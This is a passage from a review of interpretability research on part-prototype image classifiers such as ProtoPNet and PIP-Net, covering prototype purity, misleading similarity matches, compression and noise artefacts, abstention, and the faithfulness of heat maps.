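A small sample can miss the patches that differ from the majority. If 90 percent of the patches in a ball show a sun and the rest show a dog, five patches picked at random will all show suns 59 percent of the time. The reader will then confidently reach the wrong answer.

### PIP-Net and the purity of prototypes

PIP-Net's (Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network) training is meant to prevent such mixtures. Its prototypes are outputs of the network rather than stored vectors. In the most accurate version, the network divides a photograph into a grid of 26 by 26 overlapping patches and produces 768 numbers for each patch, one per prototype. A softmax makes these numbers positive and makes them add up to 1, so each can be read as the probability that the patch belongs to a given prototype. As in ProtoPNet, the model keeps each prototype's highest value across the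 patches and computes a weighted sum for each class, but the weights can't be negative. A photograph with no familiar parts gets scores near zero, so the model can abstain.

PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels, so a shared class can't force suns and dogs into the same prototype at this stage. It makes two versions of each training image and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. According to *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), the versions differ slightly in cropping and in properties such as brightness, sharpness, hue or contrast. If *z*′ and *z*″ are the lists of probabilities for one patch in the two versions, the loss is the average of −log(*z*′ · *z*″) over all patches. With two prototypes, the loss is 0 if both versions give (1, 0), but 0.69 if both give (0.5, 0.5). The loss is therefore low only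 when the two versions agree and each patch is clearly assigned to one prototype. The model could achieve this by assigning every patch to the same prototype, so a second loss encourages every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of images. PIP-Net then learns the classes while continuing to adjust the prototypes.

On CUB-200-2011, PIP-Net classified 84.3 percent of photographs correctly. It used about 495 prototypes in total, far fewer than ProtoPNet's 2,000, and only about ten for a typical photograph, four of them for the predicted class. This gives the reader much less to check.

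Nauta and colleagues measured purity to test whether each prototype stood for one thing. For each prototype, they took the ten highest-scoring images and cut out the matching patch of 32 by 32 pixels from each. They then used annotated positions of the birds' body parts to calculate how often the patches contained the same part. If nine of the ten patches contain an eye, for example, purity is 0.9. Average purity was 0.92 for PIP-Net and 0.44 for ProtoPNet. Part of this difference comes from the underlying network, since PIP-Net reached only 0.63 with a ResNet, the type of network used for ProtoPNet's figure.

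Purity measures whether a prototype consistently matches the same part, not which feature of that part it responds to. A prototype with a purity of 1 for beaks could respond to their colour, their shape or both. A prototype for anything bright blue would have low purity, even though a reader could easily understand it. Nauta and colleagues give this as a possible reason for some prototypes' low scores.

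High purity doesn't satisfy readers either. Michalski and colleagues trained PIP-Nets on birds, cars and pets, then used an algorithm to find the ten prototypes in each dataset whose patches formed the most dissimilar groups. They showed these to 54 people, 18 for each dataset. The participants judged 91.7 percent of the bird prototypes inconsistent, 86.1 percent of the car prototypes and 70.6 percent of the pet prototypes. These figures don't show how common inconsistent prototypes are, since the algorithm picked the worst cases. But the ten bird prototypes had an average purity of 0.84, so most of their patches contained the same body part. One or two exceptions in ten patches may be enough to make a reader doubt what a prototype means.

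Participants could also repair a prototype by sorting its patches into two groups. The method then duplicated the prototype and trained each copy on one group. It changed nothing else in the network except the weights connecting the two copies to the classes. Participants rated 88.3 percent of the split bird prototypes as more consistent than before. For pets, however, they agreed on the grouping only 50 percent of the time, perhaps because those prototypes mixed more than two things. In a separate test, the algorithm sorted the patches itself, and the purity of the ten bird prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy.

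A more recent method, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), records what a part is separately from how it looks. It assigns each patch to exactly one of 1,024 prototypes, with at most 16 in use for any image. For each match, it subtracts the prototype from the average embedding of the matched region and stores the difference as a code. Two wheels can therefore have the same prototype but different codes, and images with the same code show wheels that look alike. On ImageNet, a classifier that used these descriptions was right nearly as often as one that used the original network's features (83.2 percent of the time, compared with 83.4 percent). But the codes have no names, so the reader still has to compare the wheels to find out whether a code reflects their colour, their spokes or something else.

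### What remains unsolved

Elhadri and colleagues judge the earlier remedies similarly. They consider the several patches of ProtoConcepts helpful, but say the reader must still work out the shared concept. They also say that PIP-Net's prototypes look more coherent but still have no stated meaning. A later model, LucidPPN, separates colour from the other features but leaves shape and texture together. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoConcepts leaves the reader to work out the concept. They add that a concept may not always have a name, as when a radiologist recognises an unnamed type of breast tissue.

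Nobody knows how many prototypes a model should have. According to Elhadri and colleagues, sharing and pruning prototypes reduce duplication but don't identify the best number. A small set is easier to read, while a larger one allows prototypes with clearer meanings. If the set is too small, training favors merging suns and dogs into one prototype, and if it is too large, several prototypes may represent the same wing. Training the same model again can also produce different prototypes, so a reader's interpretation of one model's prototypes may not apply to the retrained one.

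Researchers also don't agree on how to measure the quality of these explanations, so it is hard to tell whether a new method is an improvement. Purity and similar measures need images with annotated parts, which few datasets have. Elhadri and colleagues report that researchers consider tests with experts on real tasks the best evidence, but rarely run them because of the cost.

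## When the nearest example does not look similar

Some matches have the opposite problem: the reader can't find any feature that the two images share. A part-prototype model may match the head of one bird with the stomach of another and still give the pair a high similarity score. This can happen for three reasons:

- nothing in the training data resembles the input, so the model returns whatever is least far away;
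- the images share something real that people overlook, such as a pose or the background;
- an artefact brings the embeddings together, such as traces of file compression or deliberately added noise.

The explanation doesn't reveal which of these has happened.

### Why there is always a match

A nearest example always exists, because one training image must be closest to the input even if all of them are far away. If the input to a bird classifier is a photograph of a teapot, the nearest training image is still a bird. ProtoPNet also finds a best match for each prototype in any image. The match's similarity score approaches zero as the distance grows but never reaches it; for example, a squared distance of 100 still gives a score of about 0.01.

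Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) point out in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that classification doesn't require a close match. The input only has to be closer to prototypes of the right class than to those of other classes. If the nearest pelican prototype is at a squared distance of 50 and the nearest swan prototype is at 60, the pelican gets the higher score, although neither is close. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet to distinguish seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives with only one prototype per group. It was right about 88 percent of the time, even though its prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched.

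Many of these models also cannot output "none of these". ProtoPNet converts its class totals into probabilities that add up to 1, so some class always has the highest probability. ProtoTree sends an image down a decision tree by checking at each node whether a prototype is present. According to Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, an image in which it detects no prototypes ends up in the leftmost leaf and gets that leaf's class.

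Sometimes the nearest example does share a property with the image, but the match is hard to recognise because people overlook that property. Papernot and McDaniel examined a network that labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Earlier researchers had presented this error as evidence of bias related to skin colour. The ten nearest examples with that label showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball of a similar colour in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket". The nearest examples were now white tennis players, dressed in white like Obama, with one hand raised and a green background. The ball, clothes, pose and background may all have mattered, but the examples don't show how much each contributed.

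### Crafted noise

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that artefacts can produce or destroy a match. They argue that people can understand a ProtoPNet's explanations only if the model rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested both directions of this condition with ProtoPNets trained on CUB-200-2011.

To make unlike patches match, the researchers started with a photograph that the model classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the bird's head. They then searched for noise that would lower the prototype's score there and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. The search took 40 small steps and could not change any colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the model still named the right species, but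 the head prototype scored higher on the stomach than it had originally scored on the head.

They tested this on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move each of the five strongest matches to another place. At least one match moved in 99.5 percent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 as the underlying network, and in 93.0 percent with the larger ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which adds similar noise to the training images, reduced these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent. But it also reduced accuracy on clean photographs, from 75.8 to 56.3 percent for ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent for ResNet-34.

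Noise like this doesn't arise by accident, so these rates don't show how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches.

Nearest examples are also sensitive to noise. Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana note in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) that if two training images are almost equally close to the input, a tiny change can reverse their order. The result also depends on which layer and distance measure the user chooses. Their method avoids that choice. It adds a small patch to the input and briefly retrains the network to put the patched input in a dummy class. It then adds the same patch to the training images and returns those that the network most confidently puts in that class. Ghosh and colleagues prove that small enough noise leaves these neighbours unchanged, provided the network assigns the patched input to the dummy class by a clear margin.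 They used visual inspection and a language model to judge how similar the retrieved images looked, which is weaker evidence than a study with independent participants. The neighbours also come from a retrained copy of the network rather than the one that made the prediction.

### Compressed photographs

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment created a situation that could easily arise by accident, for example if photographs of different species come from different sources. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all the photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20 percent quality, which leaves traces that people barely notice. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixed collection, then took correctly classified test photographs from the compressed species. For each photograph, they found the prototype that matched most strongly and checked that prototype's score on the uncompressed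 version.

The scores dropped sharply, although the two versions looked nearly the same. The order of the matches also changed, so the prototypes that seemed most important for one version were often different from those for the other. The table gives the accuracy of these models, and of others whose training images each had a 50 percent chance of being compressed, regardless of species.

| Underlying network | Half the species compressed in training: same compression in test | No compression in test | Random compression in training: half the species compressed in test | No compression in test |
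|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Removing the compression affected only half of the species, so accuracy on those species fell by more than the overall drop. If the models were initially equally accurate on both halves, they recognised only about 9 to 18 percent of the birds in the affected half without the compression traces. They had evidently learned to use compression to identify species, but their explanations showed only patches of birds.

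Random compression made the traces useless as a clue and largely restored accuracy on clean photographs. The scores also became much less erratic, though some differences remained.

Nauta and Seifert treat these results as a failure of continuity, the requirement that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They cite another study in which cropping or rotating a photograph made ProtoPNet match different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree's path through its decision tree stayed the same. Ordinary changes to an image can thus produce odd matches, though some models are more stable than others.

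### Whether people see the similarity

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how well a model's similarity scores agree with people's judgements. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Some participants rated how similar the two patches were in each match from a ProtoPNet or a ProtoTree trained on birds. They were not shown the names of the species.

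For ProtoTree, people's ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). Elhadri and colleagues reproduce one of its explanations, in which prototypes score between 0.960 and 0.993 even though they may look quite unlike the bird in question.

The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores aren't comparable between images, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation. They got −0.25 in one task (*p* = 0.49) and −0.52 in another (*p* = 0.12). They took the lack of a significant negative correlation as a sign of a gap. But these *p*-values are consistent with only ten data points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

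Odd matches also did little to help participants spot mistakes. When participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation, they accepted 73.2 percent of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6 percent of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0 and 62.8 percent. When participants had to pick the correct prediction from four, they succeeded 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 percent with ProtoTree, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and their tasks far from real use, and that an ideal study would involve experts or the users of a real application.

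Davoodi and colleagues raise several objections to this design:

- It asked people for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people understand the points on the scale differently.
- It covered only two part-prototype models and one dataset.
- It hid the models' scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which isn't how the models use them.
- It assumed that each prototype made sense on its own.
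- It used species labels to judge the prototypes, although participants may not have known the differences between 200 species.
- It marked patches with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird when the model actually responded to the background.

Their own study covered six part-prototype models and three datasets of birds, cars, and the cats and dogs mentioned above. They outlined the area where the model responded most strongly instead of drawing a rectangle. In 1,156 comparisons, participants saw two matches from different methods and chose the one whose patches were conceptually closer. In another 1,984 comparisons, they could also answer "both" or "none". In a separate experiment with 1,304 comparisons, participants judged whether the prototypes showed a relevant part of the animal or car. Participants first had to pass a qualification test, and two of every ten questions were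 attention checks.

| Method | Match chosen over another method's | Match judged similar | Prototype judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 71.9% | 43.0% | 95.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 64.5% | 40.4% | 65.5% |
| ProtoTree | 51.9% | 35.0% | 89.6% |
| ProtoPool | 48.3% | 31.7% | 61.1% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 46.1% | 35.0% | 60.3% |
| SPARROW | 43.9% | 36.7% | 51.8% |
| ACE | 22.6% | 30.6% | 53.3% |

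ACE, included as a baseline, groups similar image regions and is not a classifier. Fewer than half of each method's matches looked similar, although these were the matches that mattered most for the predictions. Four of the five later part-prototype models did worse than ProtoPNet in the direct comparison. The results for TesNet and ProtoTree show that clear prototypes don't guarantee matches that look similar. People accepted about nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches.

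The percentages in the middle column may be somewhat too low. The instructions asked participants to pick the closer match before introducing "both" as an option, so some participants may not have selected an acceptable match because the other was better. The study still supports the existence of the gap that Kim and colleagues reported, without using fine-grained ratings.

People could still predict ProtoPNet's output. Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the ten strongest matches, each with a class number and a relative score, and asked which class the model had chosen. Participants were right 96.0 percent of the time, though the test included only images for which those ten matches were enough to reproduce the model's decision. They could answer correctly from the class numbers and scores alone, without seeing any similarity between the patches.

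### Refusing a match

If nothing in the training data resembles the input, the simplest remedy is for the model to abstain. PIP-Net can do this because it doesn't convert its class scores into probabilities after training, so they can all stay close to zero.

The softmax analysed in *Beyond L2* (2026) makes each patch's values across the prototypes add up to 1, so even an unfamiliar patch must be assigned to one or more prototypes. The patch leaves the class scores low if its values are spread thinly over many prototypes or concentrated on one that has no weight for any class. If they are concentrated on a prototype that has a class weight, the patch counts as evidence like any other.

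Nauta and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds so that each model accepted 95 percent of the photographs from its own dataset, then showing it photographs from other datasets. The bird model wrongly accepted 1.1 percent of cars and 8.1 percent of pets. The pet model wrongly accepted 0.9 percent of cars and 12.9 percent of birds. A bird species outside the bird model's dataset would be a harder test for that model, because it has the same kinds of parts as the species in the dataset.

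For nearest examples, Papernot and McDaniel propose a credibility score based on how many neighbours have a different label. For an input *x* and a possible label *j*, let α(*x*, *j*) be the number of neighbours, counted over all layers, whose label isn't *j*. The method also computes this count for a separate calibration set of several hundred images, using their true labels. The support for *j* is then

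*pⱼ*(*x*) = (number of calibration images whose count is at least α(*x*, *j*)) / (number of calibration images).

The method predicts the label with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility. For example, if 100 neighbours disagree with the predicted label, and 45 of 750 calibration images have 100 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 6 percent.

Papernot and McDaniel compared credibility with the network's usual confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. When a network trained on handwritten digits was shown images of letters, the average credibility was 6 percent and the usual confidence was 33 percent. When one trained on photographs of house numbers was shown pictures of animals and objects, the figures were 15 and 52 percent. Rejecting images with low credibility would therefore exclude many unfamiliar ones. It would also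 exclude some ordinary images, but a threshold of 10 percent should reject no more than about a tenth of them, because the calibration images are ordinary too.

Credibility can still be fooled, though less easily than the network alone. An attack that made an image's first-layer embedding resemble that of an image from another class succeeded for 19.6 percent of the handwritten digits and 70.0 percent of the house numbers. Successful attacks often altered the images enough to make them ambiguous to people too. Another limitation is that credibility depends on the neighbours' labels, not on how they look. An image of a pelican could have high credibility because all its neighbours are pelicans, even if the nearest one looks nothing like it.

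Recent work also sets thresholds on the distance to prototypes. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) computes prototypes for each class at several layers of an already trained network and rejects an input if its combined score falls below a threshold. But prototypes from different classes can nearly coincide. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examined an earlier method, PALM, with six prototypes for each of 100 classes. About 9 percent of the prototypes collided with one from another class, such as leopard with tiger or rose with tulip. An input close to such a pair would pass the threshold, but its distances to the two prototypes would hardly show which class it resembled. The paper's own method removed these collisions, though its smallest separation between classes was 0.013, just above the 0.01 cutoff for a collision.

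### Training similarity to suit people

Abstention doesn't help when the model has a strong match that people find baffling. PIP-Net is meant to prevent this by training on pairs of images, each pair being two altered versions of the same image that people would still consider similar. Nauta and Seifert suggest adding compression and noise to these alterations, which would target the failures Hoffmann and colleagues found. But the model learns to ignore only the kinds of differences included in training. Michalski and colleagues report that PIP-Net users still often see prototypes with no clear meaning.

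Pardyl and colleagues tested a more recent approach, DisParQ, by giving it an image region showing part of an animal or object and asking it to find the same part in other images. On the bird dataset, its first result was correct up to 5.9 percentage points more often than that of other methods trained without labels. Their user study also supported their finding that DisParQ's concepts are more consistent across images than those of methods that rely on language. This is progress on matching the same part across images, but the reader may still not see why two parts, such as two heads, were matched.

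A more direct approach is to ask people which images look similar and train a similarity measure on their answers, as *AlignFace* (2026) does for faces. First, 78 participants made 8,880 judgements about which of two faces looked more like a third. Another 611 participants made 72,450 such choices, each about one of 20 attributes. Unlike the overall judgements, these record in what respect the faces are alike.

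A measure trained this way explains a classifier only if the classifier uses it. If a developer kept Hoffmann and colleagues' compression-sensitive model but chose the displayed examples with a more human-like measure, the examples would look convincing, but the model would still rely on compression. Randomly compressing images during training is better because it changes what the model relies on.

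### A fault or an alien similarity

A puzzling match may accurately reflect what the model computed. When noise moved the head prototype's match to the stomach, the model computed a high score there and added it to the total. The explanation was faithful, but a reader would take it to mean that the stomach looked like a head, which it did not. If no patch matches, presenting the closest one as similar is a mistake that a threshold can prevent.

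The compressed photographs are the best example of a model finding a real similarity that people can hardly see, because compression did predict the species in that collection. The explanation was still inadequate, since a picture of a bird's head gives nobody a reason to suspect compression. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images than about birds, because people can easily spot an absurd match between birds but may mistake an absurd match between scans for a discovery.

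Some odd matches have no hidden regularity behind them. The TesNet with seven prototypes was accurate although its matches looked poor, and training only required the matches to be close enough for classification. A reader who assumes that the model detected a shared property may be looking for one that doesn't exist.

One can test a suspected property by changing it and seeing whether the score changes, as Hoffmann and colleagues did by removing the compression. Nauta and colleagues use such changes to explain prototypes they call misleading, which match on an unexpected property. If the score drops, the property mattered to the match, even if no person would have thought of it. If the score stays the same, that property doesn't explain the match, and the reader has to look for another or accept that there may be none.

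## Marking the similar regions in each image

Readers can test a property by changing it and checking whether the similarity score changes, but only if they already suspect that property. Marking where in the images the similarity lies, called localisation, can narrow the search. If a heat map covers the pelican's beak but not the water behind it, the reader can rule out the water. Localisation helps only if the marked pixels are the ones that produced the score, and several studies have found that they often aren't.

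### From a grid of scores to a heat map

ProtoPNet's heat map is an enlarged version of its 7-by-7 grid of similarity scores. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each score corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 2 percent of the image. Interpolation fills in the values between the cells, so the map looks far more detailed than the 49 scores it comes from. The top 5 percent of pixels, which determine the box, cover about two and a half cells. The box can be larger and, as Davoodi and colleagues objected, may include parts of the bird that did not contribute to the match. ProtoTree sets every score except the highest to zero before it enlarges the grid, according to *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023).

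An ordinary classifier has no prototypes and therefore no grid of similarity scores. A class activation map, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows how much each cell contributed to the predicted class instead. Suppose the last grid holds the numbers *cᵢⱼₖ*, where *i* and *j* give the cell and *k* the position in its embedding. If the network averages each position over all cells and multiplies the averages by weights *wₖ*, each cell has the value

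*Mᵢⱼ* = Σₖ *wₖ* *cᵢⱼₖ*,

and the class score is the average of these values, plus a constant. With two numbers per cell and weights of 3 and −1, a cell containing (2, 1) has the value 5, and a cell containing (1, 4) has the value −1. The first cell supports the class and the second counts against it.

Chen and colleagues point out that a heat map on the input shows which parts matter but not which training examples those parts resemble. In 2019, Kenny and Keane addressed this with feature activation maps, which put one heat map on the input and another on its nearest example. These maps work only with certain kinds of network and can't separate several features from one another. Two heat maps side by side also don't show which region of one image corresponds to which region of the other. Attributions to pairs of regions are meant to solve this last problem.

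### Finding the matching region

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, wanted to mark several separate parts of the input and link each one to a part of a training image. They proposed two algorithms, both for networks that are already trained, so neither affects accuracy. One uses the network's last grid:

1. Compute an activation map for the input, such as a class activation map, and select the cell with the highest value.
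2. Retrieve the 50 training images nearest to the input. With a 7-by-7 grid, they contain 2,450 cells.
3. Compute an activation map for each of these images, and keep only cells whose value exceeds the highest value in that image divided by a constant α. With α = 5 and a highest value of 10, a cell needs more than 2.
4. Among the remaining cells, choose the one whose embedding has the smallest Euclidean distance from that of the selected cell.

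Repeating this for other important cells gives several pairs of regions. Without the third step, the algorithm might match a piece of sky in the input with a piece of sky that didn't affect how the network classified the training image. The limit of 50 saves computing time, but a larger pool might contain a better match.

The other algorithm divides the image into superpixels, which are irregular segments of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It doesn't need a grid, so it also works with vision transformers, a newer type of network. It finds the important segments of the input with LIME, an established method that hides different combinations of segments and estimates the effect of each segment. Running LIME on all of ImageNet would have taken more than a year, so Kenny and colleagues use a shortcut for the training images. They cover everything except one segment and take the network's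 score for the predicted class as that segment's importance. They then enlarge the segment to full image size, compute its embedding and compare it with that of the input's segment. This takes about 60 seconds for ten neighbours, compared with two seconds for the grid algorithm.

In one example, a network labelled a zebra a fence. The superpixel algorithm matched the blue background and the grass in the zebra image with those in training photographs of fences. A reader who saw only the zebra and a picture of a fence, with no regions marked, might well have blamed the stripes.

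### Testing the marks by covering them up

Kenny and colleagues tested the marks on 500 photographs from ImageNet and 500 from an earlier version of the bird collection. If a method marks the right region, covering that region should lower the score for the predicted class, and covering everything else should leave the score fairly high. All methods marked regions of the same size.

Class activation maps were the most consistent, and feature activation maps were somewhat worse. Superpixels did best when only the marked region remained visible. But covering a marked region in an ImageNet photograph had little effect with any method, and with superpixels it had less effect than covering a random region. Kenny and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs often contain several objects that support the label, and that a covered superpixel still shows the outline of what was there.

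A second experiment tested whether the regions marked in the training images had mattered. The researchers covered the important segments, trained the network further on the altered images and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. On birds, accuracy fell to 45.9 percent, compared with 61.6 percent when they covered random regions. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, 65.7 against 68.4 percent, although the procedure had covered about two thirds of each image, so the network could evidently use what was left. Kenny and colleagues advise some caution because the retrained network may not use the same regions as the original.

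### Do boxes inform people or persuade them?

Kenny and colleagues also asked 163 people to each judge a network's labels for 32 ImageNet photographs, each shown with its label and a nearest example. The network had mislabelled 24 of the photographs. The other eight had correct labels and served as attention checks. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers divided the mislabelled photographs into two sets of 12. One group of participants saw the first set with a box on each image and the second set without boxes, and the other group saw the reverse.

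With boxes, the average rating was 1.93 for set B and 1.77 for set A, a significant difference (*p* = 0.03). But the two sets contain different photographs, and Kenny and colleagues observe that set B received higher ratings in general, so the difference doesn't show that the boxes had any effect.

The comparison is more relevant for wrong labels that participants found fairly plausible. Three photographs in set A and four in set B had average ratings above 2. For the four in set B, the average rating was 2.83 without boxes and 3.04 with them (*p* = 0.036). In one of these ambiguous cases, the network had labelled a pot pie decorated with lemons as a lemon, and the box marked the flesh of a lemon in both images.

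This is weak evidence. The researchers separated the ambiguous photographs from the others after the experiment, using the same ratings they then compared. They also used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give a *p*-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result comes from only four photographs, and another four might give a different one.

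Even if the effect is real, its meaning is unclear. Kenny and colleagues interpret it as better calibration, meaning that people's confidence in a label comes closer to the confidence the label warrants. This is reasonable for the pot pie, since the picture contains a lemon and the box draws attention to it. But the label is wrong according to the dataset, and the boxes made people agree with it more. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this could raise ethical concerns.

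To show calibration, a study would have to establish, independently of the participants' own ratings, which wrong labels are defensible. Boxes should then raise agreement with those labels but not with other wrong ones, and should help people distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. This study couldn't test the second effect because it used correct labels only as attention checks. A third group could see boxes in random places. If random boxes raised agreement just as much, the boxes would be persuading people merely by making the explanation look more precise. The study's results are compatible with calibration, persuasion or no effect.

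### Pixels outside the box

A grid cell corresponds to a square of the photograph but also depends on pixels outside it, because each layer of a convolutional network combines every position with its neighbours. With 3-by-3 filters, a number in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5, and one in the tenth on 21 by 21. Most networks also shrink the grid several times, and each halving doubles how far later filters reach across the photograph. A cell in the last layer may therefore depend on the entire image. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that ProtoPNet's code calculates how far this dependence extends but never uses the result.

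Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the consequences. They call an explanation spatially aligned if nothing that happens outside the marked region can change the prototype's scores. If *s*(*x*) is the grid of scores for a photograph *x*, the misalignment is

Δ = max ‖*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)‖,

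where the maximum is over all images *x*′ that differ from *x* only outside the region. Nobody can check every such image, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one. It takes the prototype that matches a photograph most strongly and draws a box around the top 10 percent of its heat map. It then adds noise in 40 steps, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, to lower the prototype's score. Unlike their noise, this noise leaves every pixel inside the box unchanged.

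| Model | Fall in the prototype's score | Shift of the box | Accuracy before noise | Accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

These are averages for the test photographs in CUB-200-2011. The shift is the share of the two boxes' combined area that only one of them covers, so 0 percent would mean that the box didn't move. The score of ProtoPNet's strongest match fell by almost a quarter although nothing in the box had changed, and about 13 more prototypes of other classes ranked above it.

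The benchmark chooses the noise to do as much damage as possible, so the figures show that the surroundings can change a score, but not how much they affect it in an ordinary photograph. The effect also varies with the underlying network. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's ResNet-34 with VGG-16, whose cells depend on smaller areas, the score fell by only 7.0 percent. TesNet's stability probably comes from its similarity measure, since leaving out the training terms specific to TesNet made little difference.

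Sacha and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They passed each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the marked region blacked out, and penalised any difference between the two grids of scores. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training images with noise or grey. For ProtoPNet, the rectangles alone reduced the fall in score from 23.7 to 5.0 percent and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6 percent. Both measures together reduced the fall to 1.7 percent, with accuracy at 76.5 percent. ProtoPool improved little, with the fall in score going from 11.2 to 8.4 percent. Part of the gain may come from general resistance to noise, since the rectangles accustom a network to disturbed images. A model trained this way could still use the surroundings when they are intact.

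### Tracing the score back to the pixels

Another remedy changes how the heat map is drawn without changing the model. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced prototypical relevance propagation, which sends a prototype's similarity score backwards through the network. The method first assigns the whole score to the best-matching cell, then divides it among the positions of that cell's embedding in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the squared difference between the patch and the prototype at that position. If the embedding had only two positions, with squared differences of 0.1 and 0.4, they would receive 80 and 20 percent of the score. Each unit then passes its share back to its inputs in proportion to how much they contributed to its output, layer by layer, until the score reaches the pixels.

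Relevance propagation can mark the similar region much more precisely than the ordinary heat map, which is an enlarged grid. Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on a collection in which 15 to 20 percent of the horse photographs carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the ordinary heat map covered the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained both grass and text. Relevance propagation assigned most of the similarity score to the text.

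Xu-Darme and colleagues tested which maps are more faithful by deleting the pixels that each map ranks highest, up to 2 percent of the image, and measuring how much of the similarity score remained. For ProtoTree's matches in test photographs of birds, an average of 95 percent of the score remained when the enlarged grid determined which pixels to delete, so the pixels it ranked highest had little effect on the score. With relevance propagation, 65 percent remained. The difference was smaller for a ProtoPNet with photographs cropped to the bird, where 71 percent remained with the enlarged grid and about 60 percent with relevance propagation, perhaps because a map is less likely to miss the bird when it fills the picture.

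Gautam and colleagues also showed what can go wrong when a developer trusts the ordinary heat maps. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. The resulting ProtoPNet recognised all test stop signs that had the square but only about 6 percent of those without it. Removing the two of its ten stop-sign prototypes that seemed to cover part of the square did not solve the problem. Accuracy on signs with the square fell to 21.6 percent, but it returned to 88.8 percent after the researchers retrained the final layer's weights. Accuracy on signs without the square remained at 38.2 percent. The other eight prototypes must also have contained information about the square, though their heat maps showed little sign of it.

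In a second version, only half of the training stop signs had the square. The heat maps again linked two prototypes to the square, but removing them had no effect on signs with the square. Relevance propagation showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some degree, so removing prototypes couldn't help. Gautam and colleagues instead used the maps to sort the training images automatically by whether they had the square. Their best methods sorted more than 99 percent of the images correctly, so a developer could discard the altered ones and train a new model.

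More recent tests make relevance propagation look less dependable. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) used it to draw boxes for three models, then added mild random noise outside the boxes. If the boxes contained everything that mattered, the prototypes' scores should hardly have changed. The boxes were most reliable for PIP-Net and least for ProtoPool, and ProtoPNet's prototypes seemed to depend on wider areas than the maps showed. They conclude that the method works better when a network represents different features separately. A user would therefore have to test the maps again for each new model.

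### Prototypes on the background

Many prototypes seem to match the background instead of the bird. The model may rely on branches or water, or the heat map may just be in the wrong place. A developer would change the model in the first case and the map in the second.

Xu-Darme and colleagues found that an imprecise map often made prototypes look like background. They counted a prototype as background if less than 5 percent of its marked pixels lay on the bird. With the enlarged grid, 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 percent of the patches they matched in test photographs counted as background. With relevance propagation, only 0.5 percent of each did. For a ProtoPNet based on VGG-19, however, the more precise map reduced the share of background prototypes only from 15.4 to 10 percent.

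Later comparisons, also based on relevance propagation, found that much more of the marked area was background. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) trained each model four times on CUB-200-2011. For the five prototypes that most strongly matched each test photograph, they measured how much of the marked area lay outside the bird.

| Model | Marked area outside the bird, cropped photographs | Uncropped photographs | Accuracy, cropped | Accuracy, uncropped |
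|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 26% | 56% | 68.6% | 63.5% |
| PIP-Net | 62% | 77% | 74.4% | 71.8% |
| ProtoPool | 73% | 55% | 67.7% | 67.2% |

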